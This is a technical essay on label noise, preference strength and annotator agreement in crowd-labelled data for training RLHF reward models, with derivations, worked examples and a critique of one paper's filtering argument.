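# Label noise and preference strength in crowd-labelled data for reward models

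## How comparisons by crowdworkers become a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for better responses. Developers of large language models use it in place of human judgment during training. No one can write a formula for what makes a response helpful, and training requires scoring far more responses than people could read. Developers therefore pay people to compare a sample of responses, then fit the reward model to their choices.

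The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, usually by adding a small output layer that produces one score to a language model. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model toward responses that score well.

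Any error in the reward model therefore carries over into the language model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Meta, which used this procedure to improve the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For the twelfth version, the reward model scored the new responses higher than the old ones on 70.7% of prompts from real users, compared with 50 to 65% for versions that did well. In the live test, however, the breadth of user engagement hardly changed and its depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which training pushed the language model toward responses that the reward model scored unreliably.

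### Collecting a preference pair

An annotator sees a prompt or the conversation so far, along with two responses, and picks the better response. At Meta, some annotators read finished conversations and judge the final response, while others chat with a character live and judge after every turn. Nie and colleagues remove pairs whose responses differ too much in length or number of emojis before annotators see them, because a reward model can easily fit these surface features instead of quality.

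Developers ask for comparisons because people are inconsistent when they assign scores directly. Many annotation interfaces also record how strong a preference is. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without ties. He notes that developers still commonly reduce the answer to a binary signal for training, which can discard a lot. In the data behind *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning preference strength, 26% of annotations were ties and were left out of the experiments.

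Most datasets also hold only one label per pair. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source preference data as usually having a single yes-or-no label on a pair that appears once. The experiments in *ResponseRank* start from four annotations per comparison and draw one at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two labels per pair and could use only a small subset of one source dataset, because most comparisons in that dataset had a single annotator. Some public datasets do have several annotations per comparison. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four of them, including MultiPref and HelpSteer3, but the largest has only about 40,000 pairs after preprocessing.

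Cost is the main reason not to collect many labels for each pair. Lin and colleagues calculated how many labels are needed to estimate the share of annotators who prefer one response of a pair to within ten percentage points. If the true share is 70%, the estimate takes 81 labels at 95% confidence and 28 at 75% confidence. An evenly split pair needs 97 labels at 95% confidence. HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators compared responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, contains about 160,000 pairs. Collecting 81 labels for each would take roughly 13 million judgments, and Lambert puts the price of a single human preference at about a dollar or more. A developer with a fixed budget must also choose between relabelling an old pair and labelling a new one, which would add a new prompt to the dataset.

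Human comparisons are now one of several sources of training signal. In the November 2026 edition, Lambert covers preference training alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, for example. Lambert says an AI-generated preference label costs less than a cent, but finds that AI labels have not fully replaced human ones. As a rule of thumb, he writes, human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias.

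### From scores to probabilities

To learn from annotators' choices, a reward model needs a rule that connects its scores to those choices. Nearly all such reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength *s*, and the chance that a judge prefers item *i* to item *j* is *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). If each strength is the exponential of a score, the chance depends only on the difference between the two scores.

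Let the score gap, Δ, be the reward model's score for the response that the annotator labelled better, minus its score for the other response. The gap is negative when the reward model ranks the pair the other way round. Let the preference probability, p, be the chance that an annotator drawn from the crowd prefers that same response. The Bradley-Terry model then states:

p = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

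Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of −2 and −3, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score.

Training minimizes the log loss, −log σ(Δ), averaged over all pairs in the dataset, where log is the natural logarithm. This is equivalent to choosing the scores that make the collected labels most probable.

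| Score gap Δ | Predicted probability σ(Δ) | Log loss −log σ(Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The loss rises quickly as the gap becomes more negative. At a gap of −3, where the reward model scores the response that the annotator rejected well above the one they chose, the loss is 3.05.

The loss approaches zero as Δ grows but never reaches it, so a pair with one label always pushes its two scores further apart, whether the annotator's preference was strong or nearly arbitrary. The gap stays limited because the same network scores every pair. When similar pairs have opposite labels, they push the scores in opposite directions, and the network settles on a moderate gap. This is how binary labels can teach degrees of preference, but it works only if the network does not memorise individual labels. The risk of memorisation is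 one reason developers commonly train for only one pass over the data, as Lambert reports.

### One pair and three losses

Suppose that 7 of every 10 annotators in the crowd would choose response A over response B, so p, the probability of choosing A, is 0.7, and that the reward model, partway through training, scores A one point above B. The loss is then 0.31 for a label that favors A and 1.31 for a label that favors B, because the score gap is 1 for the first label and −1 for the second.

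The empirical loss is calculated from the labels the developer collected. With one label on the pair, it is 0.31 if the annotator chose A, which happens 70% of the time, and 1.31 otherwise.

The expected loss puts the preference probability in place of the label:

0.7 × 0.31 + 0.3 × 1.31 = 0.61

A developer never observes this number directly, because it depends on what the whole crowd would have chosen. It equals the empirical loss averaged over many imagined annotators, so the estimate from a single label is correct on average, but for this pair it is always far off.

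The clean loss uses a label that is correct by some standard outside the crowd, such as an expert's judgment. It is 0.31 if the expert picks A and 1.31 if the expert sides with the minority.

These losses favor different scores. The expected loss is lowest when A leads B by 0.85 points, the gap at which the Bradley-Terry model predicts 70%. The empirical loss has no minimum. After a label for A, it keeps falling however large A's lead grows, and likewise for B after a label for B. The clean loss has no minimum either, but it falls as the lead of the expert's choice grows. A reward model that fits the expert perfectly on this pair is therefore badly wrong about how the crowd splits, even if the expert agrees with the majority.

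What counts as noise depends on which loss is the target. If the target is the empirical loss, there is no noise, because the collected labels are the reference. If the target is the expected loss, noise is sampling error, because each label is a 1 or a 0 while the probability that an annotator prefers A is 0.7. An annotator who chose B made no mistake, and more labels on the pair would shrink the error. If the target is the clean loss, a label is noisy when it contradicts the expert, and more labels from the same crowd may not help. If the expert prefers B, then 70% of the crowd's labels are wrong, and collecting a thousand more would only give a more precise estimate of that percentage.

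*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) gives a formula for the distance between the two targets. It is written for ratings of single responses, but the algebra is the same for a pair with a yes-or-no label. To get the expected loss on noisy labels, the loss under the right label is subtracted from the loss under the wrong one, and the difference is multiplied by the chance that a label is wrong and added to the clean loss. In the example, if the expert prefers A, this is 0.31 + 0.3 × (1.31 − 0.31) = 0.61. If the expert prefers B, it is 1.31 + 0.7 × (0.31 − 1.31), which is also 0.61. The crowd and its expected loss are the same in both cases, but 30% of the labels count as noise in the first case and 70% in the second.

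A claim about label noise is thus hard to interpret unless its reference is stated, and the choice of reference matters in practice. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two experts judged every pair. Among pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

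Some pairs probably have no clean label. Pan and colleagues contrast two cases. In one, a user asks for a meeting at 10 AM and one of the responses moves it to 2 PM, so the pair is clear, with p near 1. In the other, one response offers practical help and the other offers sympathy. This pair is contested because informed annotators can disagree about it when they value different things. Pan and colleagues still assume that it has a true preference, which in their illustration favours the practical answer. Their method needs that assumption, but nothing in the example supports it, and the pair has no clean loss for anyone who considers both choices legitimate. Even on less contested pairs, as Lambert points out, the chosen response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

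### Four meanings of "consistency"

Writers on preference data use "consistent" for several unrelated properties, sometimes within one paper. The most familiar is agreement between annotators, measured by the agreement rate, A, which is the share of pairs on which two independent annotators choose the same response. If each annotator chooses a given response in a pair with probability p, they agree on that pair with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.58 when p is 0.7.

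A preference probability does not measure how consistently each annotator answers. A probability of 0.7 could come from a crowd in which 70% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, or from one in which each person chooses A 70% of the time. The expected loss is the same for both crowds, and one label per pair is not enough to distinguish them. Language models used as judges can also be inconsistent. When Jha showed three of them the same responses in both orders, their verdicts reversed on 24% to 45% of pairs.

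In statistics, an estimator is consistent if it converges on the true value as the data grow. Pan and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that their estimates of how often labels flip are consistent. A reward model trained on one label per pair can also be consistent, even if annotators often disagree. If the crowd follows the Bradley-Terry model and the network can represent the crowd's scores, its predictions will get closer to the true probabilities as more pairs are added.

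The remaining meaning concerns how much p varies from pair to pair, measured by its variance, Var(p). Lin and colleagues call annotators inconsistent when they disagree over the same pair, but use "preference consistency" to mean a low Var(p). Their argument for when single labels suffice relies on both low variance and a high average p. Agreement between annotators can rise while preference consistency falls. If p is 0.6 for every pair in a dataset, Var(p) is zero, yet two annotators agree only 52% of the time. Adding an equal number of pairs on which everyone agrees raises the agreement rate to 76% and Var(p) to 0.04.

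## When the loss from single labels approximates the expected loss

A developer with one label per pair trains on the empirical loss. Lin and colleagues propose two conditions on the preference probability p for this loss to be a good substitute for the expected loss. The intensity condition requires a high average, E(p), and the consistency condition requires a low variance, Var(p). They use these conditions to justify removing pairs with a small preference difference (PD), the absolute gap between the scores an initial reward model gives the two responses.

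### Deriving the two conditions

Take a pair in which the response labelled better leads by Δ. The empirical loss is −log σ(Δ). The expected loss also counts the annotators who would have chosen the other response:

expected loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

For the logistic function, log σ(−Δ) equals log σ(Δ) − Δ. Substituting this gives:

expected loss = −log σ(Δ) + (1 − p)Δ

The first term is the empirical loss, so the two losses differ by (1 − p)Δ. With p at 0.7 and a gap of 1, the difference is 0.3, as in the earlier example, where the losses were 0.31 and 0.61. The difference is small when nearly everyone agrees with the label or when the reward model scores the two responses almost equally.

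Lin and colleagues square the difference and average it over all pairs to get a mean squared error:

MSE = E[(1 − p)²Δ²]

They then write this average of a product as a product of two averages:

MSE = [Var(p) + (E(p) − 1)²] × E[Δ²]

The bracketed term equals E[(1 − p)²], because the average square of any quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean. It shrinks when E(p) rises toward 1 or Var(p) falls. Lin and colleagues conclude that the two losses are closer when preferences are strong and similar.

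### Why the two factors do not separate

The average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the two quantities are uncorrelated. Here, (1 − p)² must not tend to be low where Δ² is high. The published paper states no such assumption and leaves the intermediate steps to the appendix of an extended version. It also sets the preference probability p to σ(Δ), where Δ is the score gap. Pairs with large gaps then have p near 1, so (1 − p)² is low where Δ² is high.

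The factorisation holds for a reward model whose score gaps are unrelated to how strongly the crowd prefers a response. That may describe a model early in training, but at that stage a small difference between the empirical loss and the expected loss means little. For example, a model that gives every response the same score has a value of 0.69 for both losses on any dataset, however its annotators split.

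If p = σ(Δ), the difference between the losses can be computed directly, as Δ / (1 + e^Δ).

| Score gap Δ | p = σ(Δ) | Difference between the losses | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.090 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.189 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.269 | 0.072 |
| 1.28 | 0.78 | 0.278 | 0.078 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.274 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.238 | 0.057 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.142 | 0.020 |
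| 4 | 0.98 | 0.072 | 0.005 |

The difference between the single-label loss and the expected loss peaks near 0.28, on moderately strong pairs with a gap of about 1.28, where about 78% of annotators agree. The difference is smaller on close pairs because, although a single label poorly represents an evenly split crowd, the loss is nearly the same whichever response the label favours. It is also smaller on clear pairs, because nearly all annotators agree and a single label represents them well.

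Removing weakly preferred pairs can therefore make the match worse. Suppose that half the pairs in a dataset have a gap of 0.2 and half have a gap of 1.5. Computed directly, the MSE rises from 0.041 to 0.075 when the weak half is removed, whereas the factorised formula gives a fall from 0.135 to 0.075. The two calculations agree on the filtered data, where every pair has the same gap, but differ by a factor of about three on the mixed data.

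Whenever p = σ(Δ) and no gap is negative, (1 − p)² falls as Δ² rises, so the factorised value is never below the direct one. The factorised value is therefore an upper bound on the MSE, and lowering it does not necessarily lower the MSE.

The consistency condition has a similar problem. In one dataset, every pair has a gap of 1.1, so p is 0.75 throughout and Var(p) is zero. In another, half the pairs have a gap of 0 and the rest have a gap of 5. E(p) is almost the same, but Var(p) is 0.06, close to the maximum for that average. The direct MSE is 0.075 for the perfectly consistent dataset and 0.0006 for the inconsistent one.

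### Whether the argument holds on the paper's own data

One possible defence of the conclusion is that the difference between the losses falls once the gap exceeds 1.28, and Lin and colleagues' filter moves the average PD past that point. They trained reward models from three language models on HH-RLHF and reported the average PD before filtering and at each model's best setting. The average for the pairs they removed can be calculated by subtraction.

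| Language model | Share of pairs kept | Mean PD, all pairs | Mean PD, kept pairs | Mean PD, removed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 40% | 1.11 | 2.05 | 0.49 |
| Llama-2 7B | 60% | 1.28 | 1.89 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 1.33 | 2.13 | 0.53 |

A filter removes pairs without changing the gaps of the others. The losses would be closer if every pair had instead moved from a gap of 1.3 to 2.1. The removed pairs had average gaps of about 0.4 to 0.5, where the losses differ by 0.15 to 0.20. At the average gaps of the kept pairs, the losses differ by 0.23 to 0.25.

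Comparing averages gives only a rough estimate, because the difference is not a linear function of the gap. A better estimate needs the whole distribution of PD, which can be approximated by fitting a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities with a long right tail, to the mean and variance that Lin and colleagues report. For Llama-2, the fitted distribution predicts a mean of 1.86 among the top 60% of pairs, close to the reported 1.89. Under this fit, filtering lowers the factorised MSE from about 0.24 to 0.16 but raises the direct MSE from about 0.045 to 0.057. The direct MSE falls below its unfiltered value only if the filter keeps roughly the top third of pairs or fewer, and Lin and colleagues did not test keeping less than 40%.

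The defence therefore probably fails for the settings they used, at least if PD measures preference strength as they assume. Their filtered reward models led to better language models in most comparisons, but a closer match between the two losses is unlikely to be the reason.

### When the label goes against the majority

Lin and colleagues also assume that p is at least 0.5 for the response labelled better, which means that each single label matches the majority's choice. But a single annotator may side with the minority. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of the crowd and drew one label for each of 300,000 pairs, with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry model. The label favoured the response with the lower score on 33.6% of pairs, all of which violate the assumption.

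Minority labels contribute most to the difference between the losses. In the 70–30 example, where the reward model scores the majority's choice one point higher, the empirical loss is 0.3 below the expected loss for a majority label and 0.7 above it for a minority label. The squared differences are 0.09 for the majority label and 0.49 for the minority label, and the derivation includes only the 0.09.

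The same problem affects the filter. PD is an absolute value, so it is as large when the initial reward model strongly disagrees with the label as when it strongly agrees. If the score gap is −2, PD is 2 and the filter probably keeps the pair. The paper's equation then gives p = σ(−2) = 0.12, and the loss from the single label exceeds the expected loss by 1.76, more than six times the peak in the table. p rises with PD only where the initial model agrees with the label, although Lin and colleagues describe PD as proportional to p.

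Collecting several labels per pair and keeping only the majority's choice would make the assumption true, but the empirical loss would then match the expected loss less closely. A reward model that ranks pairs as the crowd does would have an empirical loss below its expected loss on every pair, so the differences would add up instead of cancelling. If every pair had a gap of 1 and a p of 0.73, the empirical loss would be 0.31 and the expected loss 0.58, regardless of the number of pairs.

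A reward model trained on majority-vote labels becomes overconfident. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) proves a version of this for logistic regression, which also turns a score into a probability through σ. The model's parameters converge to the true ones when it is fitted to individual labels, but to a multiple of them when it is fitted to the majority vote of *m* labels per example. That multiple grows with √*m*, so the model ranks examples correctly but predicts probabilities that are too extreme.

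### Treating each label as a random draw

The picture changes if each label is an independent random draw from the crowd. Let A be the response the majority prefers, p the probability that an annotator chooses it, and Δ its lead over the other response. The empirical loss is then below the expected loss by (1 − p)Δ with probability p, and above it by pΔ with probability 1 − p. These average to zero, so the empirical loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss for any fixed reward model. Its variance on one pair is:

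p(1 − p)Δ²

At p = 0.7 and a gap of Δ = 1, the variance of the single-label loss is 0.21, so its standard deviation is 0.46, compared with an expected loss of 0.61. But training uses the average over the whole dataset, which can be accurate even when no single pair's loss is close to its expected value. With 100,000 pairs at a gap of 1 and p = σ(1), the standard deviation of the average is about 0.0014, or about a quarter of one percent of the expected loss of 0.58.

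Lin and colleagues miss this because they square the difference on each pair before averaging. Their MSE measures how far apart the losses are on a typical pair, so it does not fall as the dataset grows. Their figure of 97 labels for an evenly split pair has the same limitation, because a developer can estimate the average loss well without knowing p for any particular pair.

Under this reading, filtering makes the average less accurate. If p = σ(Δ), the variance per pair rises with the gap Δ until the gap reaches about 2.4, where p is 0.92. In the dataset with gaps of 0.2 and 1.5, dropping the weak half raises the variance per pair from 0.17 to 0.34 and halves the number of pairs. For a dataset of 100,000 pairs, this raises the standard deviation of the average loss from 0.0013 to 0.0026. Both values are tiny, so the increase is a weak argument against filtering, but it does not support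 the claim that filtering brings the losses closer. Filtering also changes the target, because the expected loss over the kept pairs is not the expected loss over the original dataset.

The average loss varies with which pairs are in the developer's limited sample and with which annotators labelled them. The law of total variance separates these two parts, and replacing each label with p would remove only the second. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) makes the same point about distillation, in which a small model learns from the probabilities predicted by a larger one. It credits the observation to Menon and colleagues but adds that they left open why lower variance should make the small model more accurate. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) describes the same work more favourably, as showing that the small model inherits the lower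 variance and generalises better.

The split also helps in deciding how to spend a labelling budget. Suppose a developer can afford 100,000 labels and the pairs are of similar kinds. The developer could label 100,000 pairs once each or 10,000 pairs ten times each. Both plans have the same variance from annotators, but the second has ten times the variance from the choice of pairs. Single labels on more pairs are therefore at least as good as repeated labels on fewer pairs for estimating the average loss of a fixed reward model. Repeated labels have other uses, such as measuring agreement.

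### Memorising single labels

All of this applies to a fixed reward model, one whose scores do not depend on the labels used to evaluate it. Training breaks that condition because it adjusts the scores to fit those labels.

In an extreme case, the crowd splits 70 to 30 on every pair, and a large network memorises every label, giving the labelled winner a lead of 10 points. The empirical loss is then almost zero, but the expected loss is 4.2, far worse than the 0.69 from giving every response the same score. More pairs do not help if the network is large enough to memorise them too. The empirical loss is still an unbiased estimate of the expected loss for any reward model chosen in advance, but it is far too low for the model that training has produced.

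The loss from single labels must be close to the expected loss for every reward model that training could reach, which is harder to achieve when there are more such models. The largest of K random errors is roughly √(2 log K) times their standard deviation. With 100,000 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.0014, the largest error among a million candidate models is about 0.007, which is still small. But a network that can reproduce any set of labels on 100,000 pairs has at least 2^100,000 distinct settings. The same rule then gives an error of about 0.5, which is nearly as large as the loss itself and does not shrink as pairs are added.

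*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how one label can do this kind of damage. In its example, three responses have true scores of 1, 0 and 0, and the dataset has 1,000 comparisons of the first two responses but only one of the first with the third. If the first response wins that single comparison, which happens with probability 0.73, the fitted score of the third goes to minus infinity. Otherwise it goes to plus infinity, so in 27% of cases the fitted scores rank a bad response above the best one.

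They also trained networks of 125 million to 3 billion parameters on pairs from HH-RLHF. They relabelled the pairs by sampling from a larger reward model's Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the true probabilities were known and all the noise was random. The loss on held-out pairs began to rise after one or two passes over the data.

Stopping training early limits the damage. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all scores start equal, a single training step changes each score in proportion to the response's wins minus its losses. In the three-response example, the first response has about 462 more wins than losses, while the third can have at most one more. The first therefore ranks highest even if it lost its only comparison with the third. The proof treats each response separately, but in a neural network, training on one response also changes the scores of others, so the proof offers only an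 analogy to explain the practice of training for one pass.

Industrial experience is consistent with this. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from the AI company Cohere, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when reward models were trained on the same data a second time. To avoid this, Cohere made one pass over about 4 million lower-quality pairs and then trained on 350,000 better ones.

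Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found that the pairs reward models memorise are not mainly close ones, so filtering out close pairs may not remove the problem. They trained the same reward model on 25 subsets of each of two human preference datasets. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and left out of the other five. They measured memorisation as the difference in the probability of a correct prediction between models trained with the pair and models trained without it.

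The model predicted most training pairs correctly and would usually have done so without seeing them, so strongly memorised pairs were rare. But including a pair in the training data improved its prediction more when the annotators' preference was stronger. For pairs the model had not seen, preference strength made little difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that the model lowers its loss by widening the score gap on easy pairs it already gets right. The training objective for one dataset, PRISM, used preference strength, which may explain part of the effect there, but the pattern also appeared in the second dataset, where the model had no direct access to preference strength.

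If this holds more widely, a network can still memorise a dataset of strong preferences. It can keep lowering the empirical loss by pushing the gap on a strongly preferred pair far beyond what the crowd's split justifies.

### What convergence results guarantee

Several theorems give conditions under which a reward model trained on single labels approaches the crowd's true scores. In the simplest, which Zhu and colleagues take from standard statistics, annotators compare a fixed set of responses at fixed rates, and the fitted scores converge on the true ones as comparisons accumulate. The guarantee can fail if new data keep adding responses that appear only once. For any number of comparisons above 500, Zhu and colleagues construct a case with three responses in which the fitted model has at least a 9% chance of an arbitrarily large expected loss.

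Data for reward models look more like the second case. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out that a dataset with N responses typically has only N/2 comparisons, while estimating a separate score for each response takes on the order of N log N comparisons. A reward model can therefore succeed only by predicting scores from features that responses share. Sun and colleagues assume that these features are captured by a known embedding, a list of numbers describing each prompt and response, and that the true score varies smoothly with the embedding. If training also gets close to the lowest possible loss, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as pairs are added, even if each pair has only one label.

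Their theorem does not require high intensity or consistency. The error in the score gap is the error in the predicted probability multiplied by a factor that grows with 1/[p(1 − p)], which is 4 for an evenly split pair and about 100 at p = 0.99. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses of similar quality, which is nearly the opposite of what Lin and colleagues advise.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) addresses memorisation more directly. It bounds how much the trained model's expected loss exceeds that of the true scores. The first part of the bound is twice the largest difference between the empirical and expected losses over all networks of the chosen size, and the second is the error of the best such network. A larger network reduces the second part but increases the first, and more pairs reduce the first.

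The experiment used simulated data with ten input features and 16,384 training pairs, and networks with between 64 and about 20 million parameters. As the networks grew, the responses they selected first got better and then got worse. A wide range of sizes came close to the best result, so the developer did not need to find the exact best size.

These guarantees give little indication of how large the error is in practice. Luo and colleagues derive a bound on the squared error of the scores whose main term falls as N^(−β/(d + 2β)), where N is the number of pairs, d the number of input features and β the smoothness of the true scores. Language models with 7 billion parameters often use embeddings of 4,096 numbers. With that many features and a smoothness of 2, a million times more data would reduce this factor by less than 1%. Reward models clearly learn much faster than this, presumably because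 preferences depend on far fewer features, but the theorem does not establish this faster rate.

Aouad and colleagues trained reward models for one pass on their 300,000 single labels, a third of which went against the majority, and used the models to choose the best of many responses. They scored the choices with the large model that had supplied the labels. Quality rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, as it had with noiseless labels. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 95% of the variation with noisy labels and 99% without noise. Aouad and colleagues suspect that the noise takes more pairs to average out. Their theorem predicts the same growth under noise, but its proof relies on comparing every response with hundreds of others. In the experiment each response appeared in only one pair, so the averaging had to come from the network.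 This is good evidence that random disagreement does not prevent learning from single labels, although the "crowd" was one model that followed the Bradley-Terry rule exactly.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because stretching the scores does not change which response scores highest. By that standard, majority-vote labels are acceptable even though they push the empirical loss far from the expected loss. The argument is convincing when a developer uses the reward model to pick the best of several responses, but it is weaker for reinforcement learning, where a larger score gap pushes the language model harder toward one response.

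### Errors that do not average out

The standard deviation of 0.0014 holds only if the labels are independent, but each annotator labels many pairs and has the same habits throughout. One of the datasets in the study by Verhoeven and colleagues has about 137,000 pairs from 770 people, or 178 per person. If each person's departures from the crowd had a correlation of 0.01 between pairs, the standard deviation of the average loss would be about two-thirds higher than for independent labels. That is still small, but having the same people label more pairs would eventually stop reducing it, because the remaining error would come from which people were chosen.

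More data does not reduce errors shared by the whole crowd, and these errors appear only in the clean loss. If most annotators prefer the longer of two responses and an expert prefers the shorter, adding such pairs only brings the empirical loss closer to an expected loss that contains the same mistake.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes how wrong labels affect training when the chance of a wrong label depends on the prompt and response. Where that chance is high, the wrong labels dominate the direction in which training moves the scores, and the model fits the errors. This can happen without the model memorising individual labels, because it can learn the crowd's mistake as a general rule and apply it to new responses. Held-out labels from the same crowd will match that rule, so testing on them will not reveal the mistake.

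## Measuring whether a dataset meets the conditions

A dataset with one label per pair gives no direct evidence of how the crowd would split on any pair. The share of the crowd on the majority's side of a pair, p, is never below 0.5. To find out whether E(p) is high and Var(p) is low, a developer must buy more labels, but only for a sample of pairs. The developer draws pairs at random, collects several independent labels for each, computes the agreement rate A, and estimates the distribution of p from the labels.

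### Drawing the sample and collecting labels

Estimating p for a single pair takes many labels. Lin and colleagues calculate that an evenly split pair needs 97, and a pair on which 90% of the crowd agrees still needs 35. But E(p) and Var(p) describe the whole dataset, and errors on single pairs largely cancel across several hundred of them. With 500 pairs and two labels each, the 95% margin of error on an agreement rate near 0.73 is about four percentage points. With four labels each, it is about two and a half. These margins are nearly the same for a dataset of 20,000 pairs as for one of 2 million. The developer therefore needs about 2,000 judgments, which would cost roughly $2,000 at the price Lambert gives. Collecting 97 labels on every sampled pair would take 48,500 judgments.

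The original label can count as one of the four if the new annotators come from the same crowd and follow the same instructions. Planning for the measurement during collection is cheaper still. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts. It sent most comparisons to a single labeller but drew 10 to 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) suggests relabelling a random 5% of a finished dataset with human experts or a stronger language model. For HH-RLHF that would be about 8,000 pairs, far more than are needed to estimate a single overall rate. Expert labels would instead measure how often the crowd disagrees with the expert.

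Annotators must not see each other's answers or the original label. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest summary comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. The order of the two responses should also be random. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators favoured the second response on 41.6% of tasks and the first on 36.5%. Perhaps they tended to favour what they read last, or stronger models had written more of the second responses.

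### What the agreement rate can and cannot show

The chance that two annotators agree on a pair, p² + (1 − p)², equals ½ + 2(p − ½)². Averaging over pairs and rearranging gives:

E[(p − ½)²] = (2A − 1) / 4

The agreement rate thus fixes the average squared distance between p and an even split, and nothing else about the distribution. At A = 0.73, a typical figure for preference data, that average is 0.115, which very different datasets can produce. Every pair might have a p of 0.84, or 46% of pairs might be unanimous while the other 54% are evenly split. The middle row of the table shows a smooth spread between these extremes, using a beta distribution, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. The fourth column gives the factor that Lin and colleagues want to be small, and the last three show how four labels on a pair would divide.

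| Distribution of p when A = 0.73 | E(p) | Var(p) | Var(p) + (1 − E(p))² | 4–0 | 3–1 | 2–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair at 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.026 | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| Smooth spread | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.063 | 51% | 33% | 15% |
| 46% unanimous, 54% evenly split | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.135 | 53% | 27% | 20% |

The factor is five times larger in the last row than in the first, so an agreement rate of 0.73 is not enough to determine whether the conditions hold. These two rows are the possible extremes. For any agreement rate A, E(p) lies between A and ½ + ½√(2A − 1), and the factor is at most (1 − A)/2. The agreement rate alone would guarantee a factor of 0.026 or less only if A were about 95% or higher.

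The direct mean squared error ranks the first and last rows in the opposite order, as in the earlier comparison of a consistent and an inconsistent dataset. If p = σ(Δ), the error is 0.071 for the first row and almost zero for the last.

Many papers report Cohen's kappa instead of A. Kappa rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When annotators must choose one of two responses shown in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 2A − 1 and adds no information. On other questions, similar levels of agreement can give very different kappas. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset of 1,350 pairs of responses from AI agents that handle private information, also had annotators mark each response for leaking private details and for omitting necessary ones. Raw agreement was 78.4% for leaks and 75.8% for omissions, but kappa was 0.558 for leaks and 0.120 for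 omissions. Annotators marked only 16.5% of responses as omitting something, and two people who rarely tick a box would agree most of the time by chance. Datasets with strength ratings often report a weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size on the rating scale and can't be converted into A.

### Why the fourth label helps more than the third

A third label on each pair makes the estimate of A more precise but gives no new information about the distribution, because the share of pairs on which all three annotators agree is always (3A − 1)/2. At A = 0.73, this share is about 60% for every row in the table.

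Separating the rows takes at least four labels per pair, because the share of even splits among four labels depends on the average of (p − ½)⁴ as well as on A. A sample of 500 pairs should contain about 55 even splits if every pair has a p of 0.84, and about 101 if the dataset is a mixture of unanimous pairs and coin flips. Chance would typically move either count by seven to nine pairs, so the sample can distinguish the two cases. The four-label counts determine the distribution at these extremes, but between the extremes they leave a range of possible distributions. A fifth label, like the third, would only improve precision, while a sixth would narrow the range.

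Averaging the winning side's share of labels across the sampled pairs overestimates E(p), because small samples exaggerate majorities. Even if the crowd splits evenly on every pair, the winning side gets an average of 75% of the labels with three labels per pair and 69% with four. The developer should instead choose a family of distributions for p and find the member that best reproduces the observed numbers of 4–0, 3–1 and 2–2 splits.

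Strength ratings can't replace these counts, because a rating of "much better" reports one annotator's conviction, and another annotator may feel as strongly the other way. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) found that in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. The ratings also depend on who manages the annotators. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025), one vendor's annotators mostly rated responses as clearly better or worse, while another's gave ratings clustered around the middle of the scale. The second vendor's prompts were also different and possibly easier, so the vendors may not be the whole explanation.

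### Agreement in real datasets

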